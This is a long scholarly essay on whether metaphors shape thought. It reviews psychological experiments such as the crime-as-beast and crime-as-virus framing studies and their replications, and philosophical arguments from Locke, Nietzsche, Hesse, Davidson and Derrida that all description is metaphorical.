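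British engineers of the eighteenth century also adopted machines that regulate themselves, such as the float valve in a water tank. As the water rises, it lifts a float that closes the inlet, and as the water falls, the float drops and opens the inlet again. Adam Smith described prices in a similar way in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). When a product is scarce, its price rises, which attracts more sellers, and the extra supply brings the price down again.

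The contrast between countries has exceptions. Thomas Hobbes, who compared the heart to a spring, was English, although he did want an absolute ruler. In letters of 1715 and 1716, the German philosopher Leibniz, who wanted a world that ran by itself, mocked Newton's followers for believing in a God who had to wind up his watch from time to time. The English clergyman Samuel Clarke defended an active ruler, replying that a God who never intervened would be a king in name only.

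The similarity between float valves and markets also doesn't show which came first in people's thinking. Smith cannot have taken his idea from James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, because Watt fitted it in 1788, twelve years after Smith's book appeared. He could have known older devices, such as the fantail that turns a windmill into the wind, which Edmund Lee patented in 1745. But British writers were discussing balances of power and trade well before then. Mayr thought the influence was mutual, and that a taste for self-regulation made people readier to accept both the machines and the political ideas. To show that a machine came first in a particular case, a historian would need an author's own account of where he got the idea, like the one Gigerenzer found in Simon's letters.

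## Do people think in metaphors, or only speak in them?

Finley's argument that computing words bias psychologists depends on the more general claim that the metaphors people speak in also guide their reasoning. If someone says her memory "stores" a birthday and means only that she remembers it, the word probably does little harm. Psychologists have spent some forty years trying to find out whether such words also affect how people reason.

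### Evidence from language

Lakoff and Johnson claimed that people understand arguments partly as wars and love partly as a journey, and that everyday phrases come from this way of thinking. Lakoff (1993) wrote that scholars had long assumed metaphor was a matter of language and not of thought, and that many had forgotten this was only a theory.

Their evidence was a pattern in language. English speakers say that a couple have come a long way, are at a crossroads or are going nowhere. Lakoff pointed out that these phrases fit one mapping, in which the lovers are travellers, the relationship is their vehicle and their difficulties are obstacles on the road. People can also understand phrases that extend the mapping the first time they hear them, such as a song lyric he cites about driving in the fast lane on the freeway of love. If "crossroads" simply had a second dictionary meaning, knowing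 it would not help them understand "freeway".

The lyric is good evidence that people can use the mapping when they meet an unfamiliar phrase, but much weaker evidence that they use it for familiar phrases or when they think about love without talking.

### Murphy's objection

In *On metaphoric representation* (1996), the psychologist Gregory Murphy distinguished a strong and a weak interpretation of the theory. On the strong interpretation, a person has no detailed concept of love and understands it by consulting her concept of a journey. On the weak one, she has a separate concept of love, but the metaphor has influenced its content.

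The strong version still appears in the literature, as in a recent review, *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, which describes conceptual metaphor theory as the view that people represent one domain by re-using their representations of more concrete domains. But someone who knew love only as a journey could not tell which facts about journeys, such as needing a ticket, don't apply to love. To rule those out, she would already have to know something about love, just as the last step of Gentner's rule requires people to check an analogy against what they know of the target.

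Murphy objected that the evidence for the weak version is circular. The only reason to believe that people think of arguments as wars is that they talk of attacking a position and defending a claim, but this talk is what the theory is supposed to explain. McGlone (2007) complains that communication scholars reason in the same way in their own research when they infer people's attitudes and beliefs from the figures of speech those people use about their lives.

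Murphy also pointed out that people use several metaphors for the same thing, such as describing love as a journey, a war, a kind of madness and a physical force. If each metaphor had shaped the concept, people would think of a lover as both a fellow traveller and an enemy. His simpler explanation was that people understand arguments and wars separately, notice that both have two sides trying to win, and borrow words about war to describe arguments. This would produce the same phrases without anyone thinking of an argument as a war.

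The psychologist Raymond Gibbs replied that some of the evidence comes from experiments rather than collected phrases. He and Jennifer O'Brien had asked people to form mental images of idioms such as "spill the beans" and answer questions about the images. Different people gave similar answers about what caused the spill and whether it was deliberate. Gibbs thought they agreed because they share a mapping in which the mind is a container and ideas are objects inside it. Murphy was understandably not persuaded. People know how beans behave when they spill, so the literal words alone could produce similar images.

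Reading times are a better test. In 2000 Boaz Keysar, Sam Glucksberg and two colleagues gave people short passages that ended with an unusual metaphor. In one, a scientist called Tina was "weaning her latest child", meaning a theory. Filling the passage with stock phrases such as "prolific" and "conceiving" findings did not help people read the last sentence faster, as it should have if those phrases make readers think of theories as children. Readers were faster only when the passage had made the comparison openly. In 2008 Paul Thibodeau and Frank Durgin repeated the experiment with stock phrases that more closely matched the final metaphor, and these did help. So a familiar metaphor can sometimes call up a mapping, but readers do not seem to need the mapping to understand the metaphor.

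### Electricity, length and time

To avoid the circular reasoning Murphy described, a researcher has to measure something other than the words people choose. Gentner and Gentner's experiments with water and crowds did this by measuring students' predictions about electric current, which can be checked against physics. In the second experiment, the researchers chose which picture the students used, so the students' own preferences could not explain the difference in their answers.

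This is good evidence that people can reason with a source. However, the researchers taught the comparison explicitly to students who knew little about electricity and had few other ways to work out an answer, whereas someone who says "I wasted an hour" already knows plenty about time.

In 2008, Daniel Casasanto and Lera Boroditsky studied how people think about time, using a task that contained no metaphorical language. English speakers often describe time in terms of length, as in "a long meeting", and less often describe length in terms of time. In the experiments, small groups of people watched lines grow across a computer screen.

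1. Each line took between one and five seconds to reach its full length.
2. Every length appeared with every duration, so a line's length gave no clue to how long it had taken.
3. After each line, a symbol told the viewer to reproduce either its length or its duration with mouse clicks.

Casasanto and Boroditsky found that people thought longer lines had lasted longer, even when they had not, but the time a line lasted did not affect how long it looked in space. They found the same asymmetry in several variations of the task, and argued that it matches the one in language, where people describe time in terms of space more often than the reverse.

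Their argument depends on the direction of the effect. If people had a general sense of "more", length and duration should distort each other equally. In 2015 Zhenguang Cai and Louise Connell asked people to touch a stick they could not see while listening to a note. This time the note's duration affected judgments of the stick's length, but not the reverse. When people could also see the stick, length and duration affected each other. Cai and Connell concluded that the direction depends on how precisely people perceive the length. On this account, the lines distorted judgments of time because people see lengths more accurately than they feel durations.

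Casasanto also took part in a comparison of people and rhesus monkeys, published in 2010. The monkeys confused length and duration too, but each influenced their judgments of the other, while in people length had the stronger influence. Monkeys don't use metaphors in language, so at least part of the link between length and time must have another source. Speaking English may still strengthen the influence of length on judgments of duration.

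### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) looked for an effect of metaphor on opinions about crime, which people argue about, unlike electricity or the length of a line. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus or a real wild beast in a city. People wanted to find the source of the virus and prevent its spread, and to hunt down the beast and kill or cage it.

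Other participants then read a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and the other as a virus infecting it. The two versions gave the same crime figures and otherwise differed only in one later verb, which matched the metaphor. Participants wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each person had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools or less poverty.

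In the second experiment, only one word differed between the versions. In the third, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, to test whether the word had an effect without the metaphor. The last two experiments asked people which of four areas they would investigate, two of which involved enforcement. One experiment put the metaphor at the beginning of the report, and the other put it at the end.

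| Experiment | Answers counted | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor in several words | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Metaphor in one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Word on its own, before the report | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| Metaphor first, choice of four areas | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| Metaphor last, choice of four areas | 172 | 31% | 36% |

A difference of 17 or 18 percentage points is large for one or two words. The words had no effect when they came before the report, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that simply thinking of beasts or viruses is not enough to produce this difference. The metaphor also had no effect at the end of the report, so they suggested that people use it to interpret what they read next. Many sentences in the one-word report can be interpreted this way, such as the one that mentions the city's weakened "defense systems", which could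 keep out an animal or an infection.

In the first experiment, only 3% of participants named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most named the statistics. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that metaphors influenced even people who could not remember which one they had read.

### Attempts to repeat the crime experiments

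No experiment in the 2011 work compared the two metaphors with a neutral version, which makes it hard to tell whether the beast, the virus or both had changed people's minds. The only report without a metaphor was in the third experiment, and everyone who read it had just been thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus". In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a version that simply called crime a "problem". They also wrote versions without the later phrases that might support the metaphor, such as the one about weakened defences. In two of their four experiments, they asked people's opinions both before and after the report.

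The people in these experiments ranked five policies, and Steen and colleagues counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement. In the first experiment, with 253 Dutch participants, the average rose from 1.16 before the report to 1.44 after it. In the second, with 259 Americans, it rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Reading about a crime wave made people want more enforcement whether the report called crime a beast, a virus or a problem. The third experiment, with 252 people, found no effect of the metaphor either. The fourth had 1,026 participants, enough to detect a small effect by the researchers' calculation. The averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

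In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, was in the wrong category. In 2011, 35 people had given it an average rating of 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). In 2014, 242 people gave it an average of 37. They were also more likely to match it with the virus than with the beast.

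Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own, including only participants who had read the original report with one of the two metaphors. The table shows these participants' first choices.

| Policy | After "beast" (423 people) | After "virus" (453 people) |
|---|---|---|
| More street patrols | 28% | 24% |
| Longer prison sentences | 6% | 6% |
| Education and after-school programmes | 22% | 21% |
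| Welfare programmes and jobs | 24% | 18% |
| Neighbourhood watch and outreach | 20% | 32% |

In these data, the case for the predicted effect depends entirely on whether neighbourhood watch counts as reform or enforcement. If it counts as reform, 34% of people chose enforcement after reading about a beast and 30% after reading about a virus, as the theory predicts. If it counts as enforcement, readers of the virus version were more likely to choose enforcement. Among people who chose one of the other four policies, 43% chose enforcement in each group, and the beast readers were somewhat keener on jobs and welfare. The metaphors do seem to have affected how many people chose neighbourhood watch, and outreach is a sensible response to a contagious disease.

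The more important result therefore comes from a further experiment, in which 521 people chose only between street patrols and education. Of those who read about crime as a beast, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who read about it as a virus. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a p-value of 0.039, which would mean that a result at least this strong would turn up about 4% of the time if the metaphor had no effect. However, they tested whether more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, which most psychologists would not count as significant.

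The estimated effect had also shrunk. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that the metaphor made a bigger difference than being a Democrat or a Republican. In the 2015 experiment with two policies, the metaphor shifted opinion by 8 points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first experiment and let people write their own proposals. Their 115 participants, nearly all students, favoured enforcement more after reading about a beast, but the difference was significant only in a test that looked for a difference in one direction and left out the quarter of participants who proposed as many reforms as enforcement measures. When Christmann and Göhring included everybody, as in the original analysis, the difference was not significant. FORRT,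 an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of repeated studies that lists this as the only repeat of the 2011 work and, based on the abstract, records it as successful.

A single word can probably shift opinions about crime a little, though by less than the first experiments suggested. A new experiment, with the sample size and the classification of each answer fixed in advance, would be more informative than another reanalysis.

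### Metaphors across political topics

The crime experiments are a small part of the research on metaphor and opinion. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined the results of 91 experiments, which had 34,783 participants in total. Each experiment compared a metaphorical political message with a non-metaphorical one, so Steen's experiments qualified but the 2011 crime experiments did not.

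Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation. The overall effect was a *d* of 0.11, which is small. For the 55 experiments that varied metaphorical words, it was 0.04. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who had read the metaphor would lean further in its direction than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 51% of the time. Metaphorical words had a larger effect on factual beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem (*d* = 0.27), than on attitudes, such as which policy to support (*d* = 0.03).

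The other 36 experiments, which tested what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts, produced a larger effect, 0.22, but are harder to interpret. For example, a news story might treat an election as a game by reporting who is ahead in the polls, without using any words from sport. Its readers get different information from people who read about the candidates' policies. If they become more cynical about politics, the cause may be that information rather than any comparison with games.

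Even the small average may be too high. Experiments in journals found an effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for those in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, though the difference could be due to chance. Smaller experiments also tended to find larger effects, as you would expect if small studies that found nothing were less likely to be published.

On the other hand, experimenters may be testing mild metaphors. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, compared experiments with analyses of real political texts and found that the metaphors in the texts were typically more negative and more extreme. People also hear such metaphors for years, whereas participants in an experiment usually read one for about a minute.

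Recent experiments have studied other effects of metaphor. *Metaphors and Linguistic Intimacy in Ad Populum Arguments* (Ervas, 2026) tested metaphors in arguments that a claim is true because many people believe it. New, negative metaphors made people less willing to accept the conclusion as logical, while familiar, positive ones made them feel closer to the group that held the belief, and so more willing to agree. Metaphor seems to work here through a sense of belonging, which is different from people drawing inferences about crime from what they know about viruses.

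In the three experiments of *Does slow flow mean calmness?* (2026), people associated words for positive emotions with slowly flowing water and words for negative emotions with turbulent water. The results were consistent, but they can be explained without a metaphor. Most people find calm water pleasant and rough water unpleasant, so participants may have matched the words to the water by pleasantness alone.

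Metaphors may matter most when people need them to understand the subject. Steen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their result, since their participants could understand crime without comparing it to a beast or a virus. It would also explain why the electricity experiments found such clear differences with so few students. A student who does not know what a resistor does has to rely on the image of a pipe or a gate to work out an answer.

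### The career of metaphor

How much a metaphor affects thought may also depend on its age. In *The Career of Metaphor* (2005), Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand new metaphors differently from familiar ones. The first people to hear "a gene is a blueprint" had to compare genes with architects' drawings and work out what they have in common. After enough such comparisons, "blueprint" acquired a second, more abstract meaning, roughly "anything that specifies how to build something". A hearer can now put genes straight into that category without thinking about architects.

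Bowdle and Gentner tested this using the difference between "is" and "is like". "A robin is a bird" puts the robin in a category, while "is like" asks for a comparison. If they are right, "is like" should suit new metaphors, and "is" should become more natural as a metaphor grows familiar. People's preferences followed this pattern, and people also understood new comparisons faster with "is like" and familiar ones faster with "is".

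Bowdle and Gentner also tried to make new metaphors conventional in the laboratory. People read several new similes with the same source, such as "a figure skater is like a butterfly" and "an acrobat is like a butterfly". They were then more willing to accept another butterfly comparison with "is" instead of "is like". A few minutes of practice had apparently begun to turn "butterfly" into a name for a kind of graceful performer.

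Other psychologists think a metaphor's quality matters more than its age. Glucksberg and Catrinel Haught argued in 2006 that people can treat a new metaphor as a category immediately if it is good enough, such as calling a lawyer "a well-paid shark". In the same year Lara Jones and Zachary Estes reported that a metaphor's quality, meaning how well the source captures something important about the target, predicted people's responses better than its familiarity did. People repeat good metaphors, so quality and familiarity are hard to separate outside the laboratory.

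Murphy's doubts about everyday phrases look reasonable. "Waste" now applies to money, time, food and talent, and its general meaning is "use badly". Someone can say that she wasted an hour without thinking of money. But she can still revive the comparison with money by adding that she would like a refund. This fits the reading-time experiments, in which stock phrases helped with a new metaphor only when it was closely related to them.

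Psychologists' own vocabulary has changed in a similar way. Someone who writes that the brain "processes" a sound may no longer be thinking of a computer, but the word's abstract meaning can still include assumptions from its source. If "store" has come to mean "keep something unchanged until someone needs it", then a psychologist who says that people store memories is claiming that memories stay the same, whether or not she thinks of a warehouse or a disk. She can test that claim without asking what picture she had in mind.

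### Analogies in the laboratory

All these experiments tested members of the public or students. In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar watched scientists instead. He spent a year with four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States, recording their meetings and interviewing their members. Meetings suited his purpose because scientists do much of their reasoning aloud there, as they explain unexpected results and argue about what to do next.

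Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and only two had a source outside biology. In the rest, the scientists drew on earlier experiments with the organism they were studying, or compared it with a different organism. For example, a biologist who doesn't know what a gene does might look for a similar gene in another organism whose function is already known. The scientists used analogies from within biology to form hypotheses and to plan or repair experiments, and the two from outside it to explain an idea to somebody else.

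Dunbar also found that the scientists often forgot their analogies. When he later asked how they had reached a result, they seldom mentioned the comparisons he had recorded. Historians of science mostly have to rely on memoirs and letters, which may therefore leave out routine comparisons and keep the striking ones. Simon's letters warrant some caution too, since he wrote to Gigerenzer and Goldstein decades after learning to program.

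People can also draw analogies from sources far from the problem. Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar collected analogies from newspaper coverage of the 1995 referendum on independence for Quebec. About three quarters had sources outside politics, such as family life, medicine and sport. A journalist or politician needs a source that every reader knows, whereas a biologist talking to colleagues can use a specialist source that has much more in common with the problem.

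If Dunbar's laboratories are typical, scientists are unlikely to get their next hypothesis from a telephone exchange or some other everyday machine, and more likely to use such a machine to explain their field to outsiders. Popular books and public lectures, which supply much of the familiar list of machines, would then be a poor guide to how researchers reason. This objection mostly does not apply to Gigerenzer's examples. The analysis of variance was close to Kelley's own work, since he and his colleagues used it in their research.

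But molecular biologists in the 1990s had a well-developed theory and thousands of earlier experiments to draw on. Psychologists who wanted to explain hidden mental processes in the 1950s had far fewer nearby sources, because behaviourists had avoided the subject for decades. That may be partly why those psychologists looked to the computer. Evidence from four laboratories in one mature science therefore cannot show how researchers start a new one.

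Dunbar also counted the comparisons that scientists made during the meetings. A biologist who says that a cell "transcribes" a gene, or that "messenger" RNA carries the genetic "code", is using standard terms that nobody would count as new analogies. Yet these terms came from writing and communication, and she learned them as a student, before she had results of her own to compare. If technology influences research through words like these, a count of analogies in meetings is unlikely to detect it, and so is an experiment with a one-page report.

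## Is all description metaphorical?

If standard biological terms such as "transcribe" still count as metaphors, scientific prose is full of them. Some philosophers go further and hold that all description is metaphorical.

People who conclude that all description is metaphorical do so for quite different reasons. Some argue from the history of words, some from what people do whenever they apply a general word to a particular thing, some from the difficulty of defining metaphor, and some from questions so large that people can only answer them with an image. An objection to one of these arguments may not affect the others. "The current flows through the wire" is a useful sentence to test them on, because electricians take it as a plain statement of fact even though it describes electricity in words for water.

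### The history of words

The historical argument builds on an idea from John Locke. He observed in 1690 that "spirit" first meant breath and "angel" a messenger, and he suspected that the names of all things beyond the senses had begun in a similar way.

1. The earliest words named things that people could see, hear or touch.
2. When people needed words for things they could not perceive, they extended the words they had.
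3. Extending a word in this way is making a metaphor.
4. So every abstract word is a metaphor, however worn.

The novelist Anatole France wrote a comic dialogue on this question in *The Garden of Epicurus*, which the philosopher Jacques Derrida discusses in *White Mythology* (1974), first published in French in 1971. France's character Polyphilos compares metaphysicians to knife-grinders who grind the heads and values off coins and then claim the coins are good in every country. He takes an abstract sentence from a history of philosophy, "The spirit possesses God in proportion as it participates in the absolute", and restores the oldest meaning of each word. "Spirit" becomes breath, "God" becomes the shining one, and "the absolute" becomes what is altogether loosed. The result sounds like an ancient hymn. Polyphilos concludes that people can express abstract ideas only by analogy, but his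 opponent Aristos leaves unconvinced.

Aristos had good reason to be unconvinced, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. "December" comes from the Latin for "ten", but it now names the twelfth month. An abstract word can likewise start as a metaphor and stop being one. *What Metaphors Mean*, by the philosopher Donald Davidson (1978), gives the example of the mouth of a bottle. Bottles presumably did not always have mouths in the literal sense, and the first people to use the word for them made their hearers notice a likeness between a bottle and a face. Now that "mouth" is the ordinary word for the opening, there is nothing left to notice. The old image may still guide people's thinking without their knowing it, but etymology is no evidence of that, because it is a claim about present speakers.

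The third premise is doubtful too. When John Donne wrote in a poem that our blood labours to beget "spirits", he meant the word literally, though he was wrong about blood. Modern readers take it as a metaphor, but Davidson cites a sermon in which Donne describes spirits as the thin and active part of the blood, midway between body and soul. People who called the soul a breath may likewise have believed that it was one. If so, the word acquired its abstract meaning as their beliefs changed, without anyone having to make a metaphor.

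Even if the whole argument worked, it would not show that *all* description is metaphorical, because its first premise is that the earliest words were not. The philosopher Borislav Mikulić makes this point in *Reassessing the All-Pervasiveness Assumption of Metaphors*, where he argues that a metaphor has to be made from an expression that isn't one yet. Derrida doesn't endorse Polyphilos either. He notes that Polyphilos assumes that language was once purely sensory and that scholars can always recover a word's original meaning. Polyphilos also sorts meanings into physical and metaphysical, a distinction he gets from the philosophers he is mocking.

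The test sentence has probably shifted between literal and metaphorical use. "Current" comes from a Latin verb for running, and English speakers used it of rivers long before they used it of electricity. But many eighteenth-century experimenters, including Benjamin Franklin, thought electricity was a fluid, so they probably meant it literally when they said it flowed. Some nineteenth-century physicists kept the word "flows" but didn't believe in the fluid, so for them it was closer to a metaphor. Physicists then discovered that a current in a metal consists of moving electrons, and "flows" could be literal again.

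Davidson describes a newspaper headline that changed in the same way. When the New York Mirror thought Ernest Hemingway had died in a plane crash, it printed "Hemingway Lost in Africa", using "lost" to suggest he was dead. When he turned out to be alive, the paper kept the headline and let readers take it literally. Whether a sentence is a metaphor can depend on what its users believe about the world, and a dictionary of word origins does not record those beliefs.

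### Calling two leaves by one name

In *On Truth and Lie in an Extra-Moral Sense*, a fragment from 1873, Friedrich Nietzsche argues that metaphor begins before speech. A nerve stimulus becomes an image, which he calls the first metaphor. A sound then imitates the image, which is the second. Each step leaps into an entirely different sphere, so he thinks we learn as little about things from words as a deaf man would learn about sound from patterns in vibrating sand.

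1. No two things are exactly alike.
2. A general word such as "leaf" covers countless things, so anyone who uses it overlooks the differences between them.
3. Overlooking differences in order to give one thing the name of another is what people do when they make a metaphor.
4. So every use of a general word is metaphorical.

Unlike the historical argument, this one applies to words like "cat" and "mat" as well as to "spirit". Nietzsche infers that truths are illusions whose origin people have forgotten, like coins that have lost their pictures and are now only metal.

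Mary Hesse, known for her account of neutral analogies in scientific models, gave a more careful version in the 1980s, partly in *The Construction of Reality* (1986), written with the computer scientist Michael Arbib. She started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping "family resemblances". Valentina Favrin and Pietro Storari illustrate this with five objects and their features in a chapter of Ervas and Sangoi's *Metaphor and Argumentation* (2014).

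| Object | Features |
|---|---|
| P1 | A, C, D |
| P2 | A, B, D, E |
| P3 | B, C, D |
| P4 | B, C, E |
| P5 | B, D |

None of the features belongs to all five objects. P1 shares two features with P2, and P2 shares two with P4, but P1 and P4 share only one. Anyone who puts all five in one class has treated some resemblances as more important than the differences, and speakers of another language might choose differently. A longer list of features would not remove the need to choose, because each feature's name is itself a general term, and someone still has to judge that the D in one object is enough like the D in another.

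Rorty and Hesse (1987), in *Unfamiliar Noises*, debated what follows from this. Hesse argued that all language is metaphorical "in a carefully specified sense". In her view, calling a man a wolf is like recognising another wolf and saying "That's an X again", except that the resemblance is less familiar. The philosopher W. V. Quine had similarly suggested that a child who extends a newly learned word to one more case by analogy makes a metaphor, but a "stillborn" one, because it immediately becomes standard usage.

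The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is much weaker, because people do more than overlook differences when they make a metaphor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a metaphor often relies on features that we only pretend the source has, as when someone calls a man a gorilla. The speaker knows that the man isn't a gorilla and expects her hearers to know it too. A botanist who calls a specimen a leaf thinks that it is a leaf, and she would withdraw the word if it turned out to be an insect. Metaphor and classification both depend on likeness, but that doesn't make classification metaphorical, since a portrait also depends on likeness and isn't a metaphor for its sitter.

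Nietzsche's first argument uses the word "metaphor" even more loosely. A nerve stimulus may cause an image, but nobody understands the image by thinking of the stimulus, which most people know nothing about. His argument also depends on ordinary knowledge of nerves, although he says in the same passage that we have no right to infer an outside cause from a stimulus.

Nietzsche's argument also has a practical drawback. It makes "wire" as metaphorical as "flows", since no two wires are exactly alike. But a physics teacher has to warn her pupils that a current does not drip out of a cut wire, and she has no similar warning to give about "wire". She needs a distinction between the two words that the argument does not provide.

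### Does "metaphorical" need a contrast?

Someone who claims that all description is metaphorical has to explain what a literal description would be, but doesn't have to produce one. A common objection is that "metaphorical" loses its meaning if nothing is literal, and Mikulić warns that metaphor becomes trivial if everything in our thinking consists of it. In this simple form, the objection is unconvincing. "Mortal" applies to every human being and still tells us something, because we know what it would be like not to die.

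Nietzsche wrote that a correct perception would be "the adequate expression of an object in the subject", which he thought was a contradiction. But if literal description is impossible by definition, calling a description metaphorical means only that words are different from the things they describe, which nobody had denied.

Hesse gives a better answer, which keeps the distinction between literal and metaphorical but makes it a matter of degree. On her account, a word is more literal the more familiar it is, the easier it is to learn and the more closely it is tied to what people can observe. Scientists and logicians need such words because they want a technical term to mean the same thing every time. This account largely meets Max Black's demand that anyone who rejects the everyday distinction explain why it works so well. It also makes her thesis less dramatic, because "wire" is still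 literal in the only sense the physics teacher cared about.

Davidson's theory leads to another objection. A critic once called Tolstoy "a great moralizing infant". Davidson thinks "infant" has only its ordinary meaning here, whereas most theorists would say it has a special meaning as well. On his view, the sentence is false, since Tolstoy was an adult. It makes the reader look for ways in which Tolstoy resembled an infant without stating them, just as a joke or a bump on the head can make someone appreciate a fact without stating it. If "infant" had acquired a wider meaning that covered Tolstoy, the sentence would be literally true and no longer a metaphor.

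If metaphors work through the ordinary meanings of words, a language could not consist entirely of metaphors, because its words would have no ordinary meanings. This argument doesn't depend on all of Davidson's theory. Unlike Davidson, Searle thinks a metaphor has a content, which is what the speaker means by it, but he agrees that the sentence has only its literal meaning. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that Davidson later seems to have moved to a view like Searle's.

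Hesse can answer that a new metaphor needs only an *established* use to build on, and that this use may once have been a metaphor itself. This seems right, and it brings her close to her opponent Richard Rorty, who defended Davidson in the debate but also did not think that literal words mirror reality. Rorty called a use of words literal when anyone who knows the language can understand it. He compared a new metaphor to the call of an unknown bird in the forest, which may cause people to change their beliefs but gives them no argument for doing so. If people repeat the metaphor until they can argue from it, it begins to convey information, but by then it has become a dead metaphor.

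Both philosophers therefore think that usage determines what is literal and that the boundary moves. They disagree about whether a live metaphor can express knowledge. Hesse objects that Rorty assumes the answer when he treats predictable language as the only kind fit to express beliefs. She says people usually know how to respond to a metaphor and do not flounder until they reach "the cleared space of the literal", a phrase that is itself a metaphor people understand. She is probably right. The first person to compare electricity to water in pipes could be wrong about resistors, and it is hard to see how unless the comparison made a claim about them.

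Rorty remarks in a footnote that his side has to deny that dead metaphors are metaphors, while those who find metaphor throughout language have to count them as metaphors. Much of the dispute about whether *all* language is metaphorical depends on this choice. Even if dead metaphors are counted, their number does not show how people think.

### Where does understanding begin?

Lakoff and Johnson's theory is about understanding one domain in terms of another, which raises a different problem for the claim that all description is metaphorical. If people understood everything through something else, they might understand electric current through water, water through some third thing, and so on. If this chain never ended, nobody would understand anything, so it must either stop at something people understand directly or return to where it started.

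Lakoff and Johnson ask in *Metaphors We Live By* whether people understand any concepts without metaphor, and suggest that the best candidates are simple spatial ones such as "up". People stand upright and move their bodies all day, so they don't need a comparison to grasp what "up" means. Lakoff was more definite in 1993, when he wrote that neither "The balloon went up" nor "The cat is on the mat" is metaphorical, though he thought that metaphor becomes normal once people talk about emotions or abstractions. The best-known advocates of conceptual metaphor thus reject the claim that all description is metaphorical. They qualify this by holding that culture influences even our most direct physical experience, but an experience can depend on culture without being a metaphor.

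A chain that returns to its start need not be hopeless, because people may learn many words together, each partly through the others. Hesse thought of language as a network of this kind. But she also thought the network connects with the world outside language, and that people must learn some of it by recognising likenesses they cannot put into words. Favrin and Storari explain that she used this to stop the regress of features in the family-resemblance argument. Even before people have any theory, their physiology partly determines which likenesses they notice. Recognising that two things look alike does not require a source and a target, so Hesse's regress ends in something that isn't a metaphor in the usual sense.

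On this account, "flows through" needs little explanation. Someone who has watched water run along a ditch can understand movement along a path without comparing it to anything else, and may then use that understanding to make sense of electricity.

### Do equations leave their source behind?

Physicists can describe an electric current, and students can calculate it, without thinking of water. Its definition is I = Q/t, where Q is the electric charge that passes a point in the wire during time t. If 3.2 coulombs pass in 2 seconds, the current is 1.6 amperes, or about 10¹⁹ electrons a second.

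By definition, current is the rate at which charge flows, so "the current flows" is, strictly speaking, a little like saying that a speed moves. The electrons also move much more slowly than the phrase suggests. In a copper wire with a cross-section of one square millimetre, electrons carrying 1.6 amperes drift at about 0.12 millimetres a second. They take more than two hours to travel a metre, although a lamp at the end of the wire lights almost at once.

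In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez deny that mathematics escapes metaphor in this way. They argue that people understand addition as putting collections of objects together, numbers as points along a path, and multiplication by −1 as a half-turn around zero, which takes 3 to −3 and −3 back to 3. They make an exception for the ability to recognise very small numbers at a glance, which babies seem to have before they learn any metaphors.

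The content of a theorem doesn't seem to depend on the picture someone learned it with, though Lakoff and Núñez may well be right about how people learn arithmetic. No collection contains minus three apples, but a path can have a point three steps behind its start. If −3 got its meaning from these pictures, people who learned with apples would mean something different by it than people who learned with paths. But mathematicians prove results about −3 from rules that mention neither apples nor paths. David Hilbert reportedly remarked that geometers should be able to replace "points, lines and planes" with "tables, chairs and beer mugs", because their proofs use only the stated relations between the objects. Philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, such rules describe.

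Equations make it possible to calculate an electric current without picturing a river, but they don't by themselves specify what is being calculated. I = Q/t would work equally well for litres of water passing through a pipe, so somebody has to state that Q stands for electric charge and explain how to measure it.

Nietzsche would have disagreed with Lakoff and Núñez on this point. He thought we impose time, space and number on things, as a spider spins its web. But he wrote that making metaphors "already presupposes these forms", so he did not count the forms themselves as metaphors.

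### Can anyone define metaphor without using one?

Derrida's argument is about philosophers' attempts to explain metaphor.

1. A general account of metaphor needs concepts such as transfer, figure and proper meaning.
2. These concepts are themselves metaphors. The word "metaphor" comes from the Greek for carrying something across.
3. So every account of metaphor relies on at least one metaphor that it has not explained.
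4. So philosophers cannot mark off metaphorical language from a position outside it.

Derrida asks how anyone could describe a metaphor wearing out without using an image like France's coins. He adds another image with the French word *usure*, which means both wear and usury. As a word circulates, it loses its original picture but also gains new abstract uses, much as money earns interest. Psychologists have the same difficulty with their technical terms, since a "source" can be a spring, a "target" is something to shoot at, and "mapping" comes from cartography.

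Derrida does not simply conclude that everything is metaphor. He thinks the concept of metaphor belongs to philosophy, along with pairs such as the physical and the metaphysical, so philosophers can neither do without it nor bring it fully into view. *Derrida, "White Mythology," Metaphor and Perspective* quotes his remark that philosophy could perceive its metaphors "only around a blind spot or central deafness". The essay also questions why basic pairs such as literal and figurative should be so different from other terms that nobody can examine what lies behind them.

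The second premise has the same weakness as the historical argument, unless "transfer" is still a metaphor to the people who use it today. Derrida knew that etymology was not enough, and warned that looking for the hidden history of a metaphor in a concept favours the concept's past over its place in the present system of language.

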